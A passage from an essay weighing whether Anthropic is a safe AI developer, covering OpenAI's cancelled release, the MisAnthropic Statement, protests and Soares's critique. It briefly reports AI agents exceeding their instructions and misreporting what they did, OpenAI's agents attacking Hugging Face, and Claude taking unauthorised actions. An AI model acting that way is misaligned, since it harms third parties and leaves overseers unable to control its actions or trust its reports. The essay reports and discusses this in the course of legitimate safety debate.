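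In one respect, this was a bigger step than Anthropic's delay of Mythos, because OpenAI cancelled its model's release while Anthropic only postponed a general release. OpenAI did release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The companies' reasons also differed, as Anthropic was worried about what people might do with Mythos and OpenAI about what its model might do on its own.

OpenAI had lower grades than Anthropic in the July Index but gave up a finished product because of how the product behaved, so rB may be closer to rA than Anthropic's defenders assume. The decision may also be an example of the race to the top. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also made such behaviour an obvious liability. Internal messages showing that OpenAI's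 staff cited Anthropic's example would be much better evidence of Anthropic's influence.

If Anthropic did influence the decision, that weakens another part of its defence, because the more careful its rivals become, the less it matters whether Anthropic or one of them leads. If the race to the top succeeded completely, Anthropic would have little reason to stay in front.

OpenAI's published reason also shows how hard it is to find an absolute standard in practice. Both results that Jain described were comparisons with an earlier model. A new model could do better than its predecessor on every test and still be dangerous, especially if it was much more capable.

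Anthropic had already paused some of its training after Claude took unauthorised actions. In September, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that both companies were slowing or pausing some training and releases, but "neither is stopping". Both have therefore made real sacrifices for safety, but not the much larger one of leaving the race.

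### The best available and still not good enough

Mowshowitz concludes from the exchange between Calvin and Amodei that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic has a relatively strong but inadequate safety culture. In his view, people's opinions of the company depend on what they think would be sufficient. If AI safety mainly requires competent people who care about the future, he thinks Anthropic could succeed after fixing some poor operations. If the problems are much harder, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone".

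The disagreement is more about whether Anthropic's methods will work on much more capable systems than about whether the company is good or bad. Two people could agree about everything Anthropic has done and still reach opposite conclusions on that question. Evidence about whether alignment methods keep working as models improve would help, but more evidence about Anthropic's character won't settle it.

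*The MisAnthropic Statement* is harsher, concluding that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It says that Anthropic is racing to build systems that the company has warned could escape human control, and that it has weakened its safety pledges while using its reputation to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the campaign behind the statement, which appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

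One of them was Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index. The statement doesn't compare Anthropic's safety with anyone else's, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's first place among the nine companies in the Index.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a "rare coalition", and they don't all want the same thing. One signatory, Nate Soares, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued for stopping the race to superintelligence. Another, Guillaume Verdon, is a well-known advocate of building AI faster, and a third, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI. The signatures show that many prominent people distrust Anthropic's safety claims, but not that they agree on how safe a developer has to be.

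People who want every developer to stop take the clearer position that Anthropic should stop too, even if it is the safest. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. One of the speakers was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. He says he has no confident answer, but he is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility also has a greater one, to do everything they can to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary.

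This objection is strong because it holds even if Anthropic is careful and right to compete. The inequality compares only two options, competing and staying out. Soares adds a third, which is to compete and use the resulting money, influence and expertise to end the race. Anthropic could satisfy the inequality while doing much less good than it is able to.

Amodei responds as he does to calls for a pause, partly by pointing to the benefits he expects from AI. He began his career as a biologist and went into AI partly because he thought it would eventually do the most to speed up medical research. People who are already ill could die because of a delay, and the inequality does not account for those deaths. But the risk of a catastrophe would fall on billions of people who never agreed to it, and many of them would get the same cures a few years later if developers slowed down.

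He also believes that with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small", although never zero. This is close to an absolute standard, and the present situation looks bad by it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at around 15–25%, which is not very small. Part of that risk presumably comes from careless rivals, so the figure isn't an estimate of the risk from Anthropic alone, and Anthropic's own safeguards can reduce only some of it.

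The rest depends on changing what everyone else does, as Soares demands. Anthropic's recent record on this is mixed. Amodei's November proposals would let the government stop any company, including his own, from training or deploying a model too capable for its safeguards. The draft bill Anthropic was showing to Congress only weeks earlier would have required the government to first convince a court that the danger was imminent.
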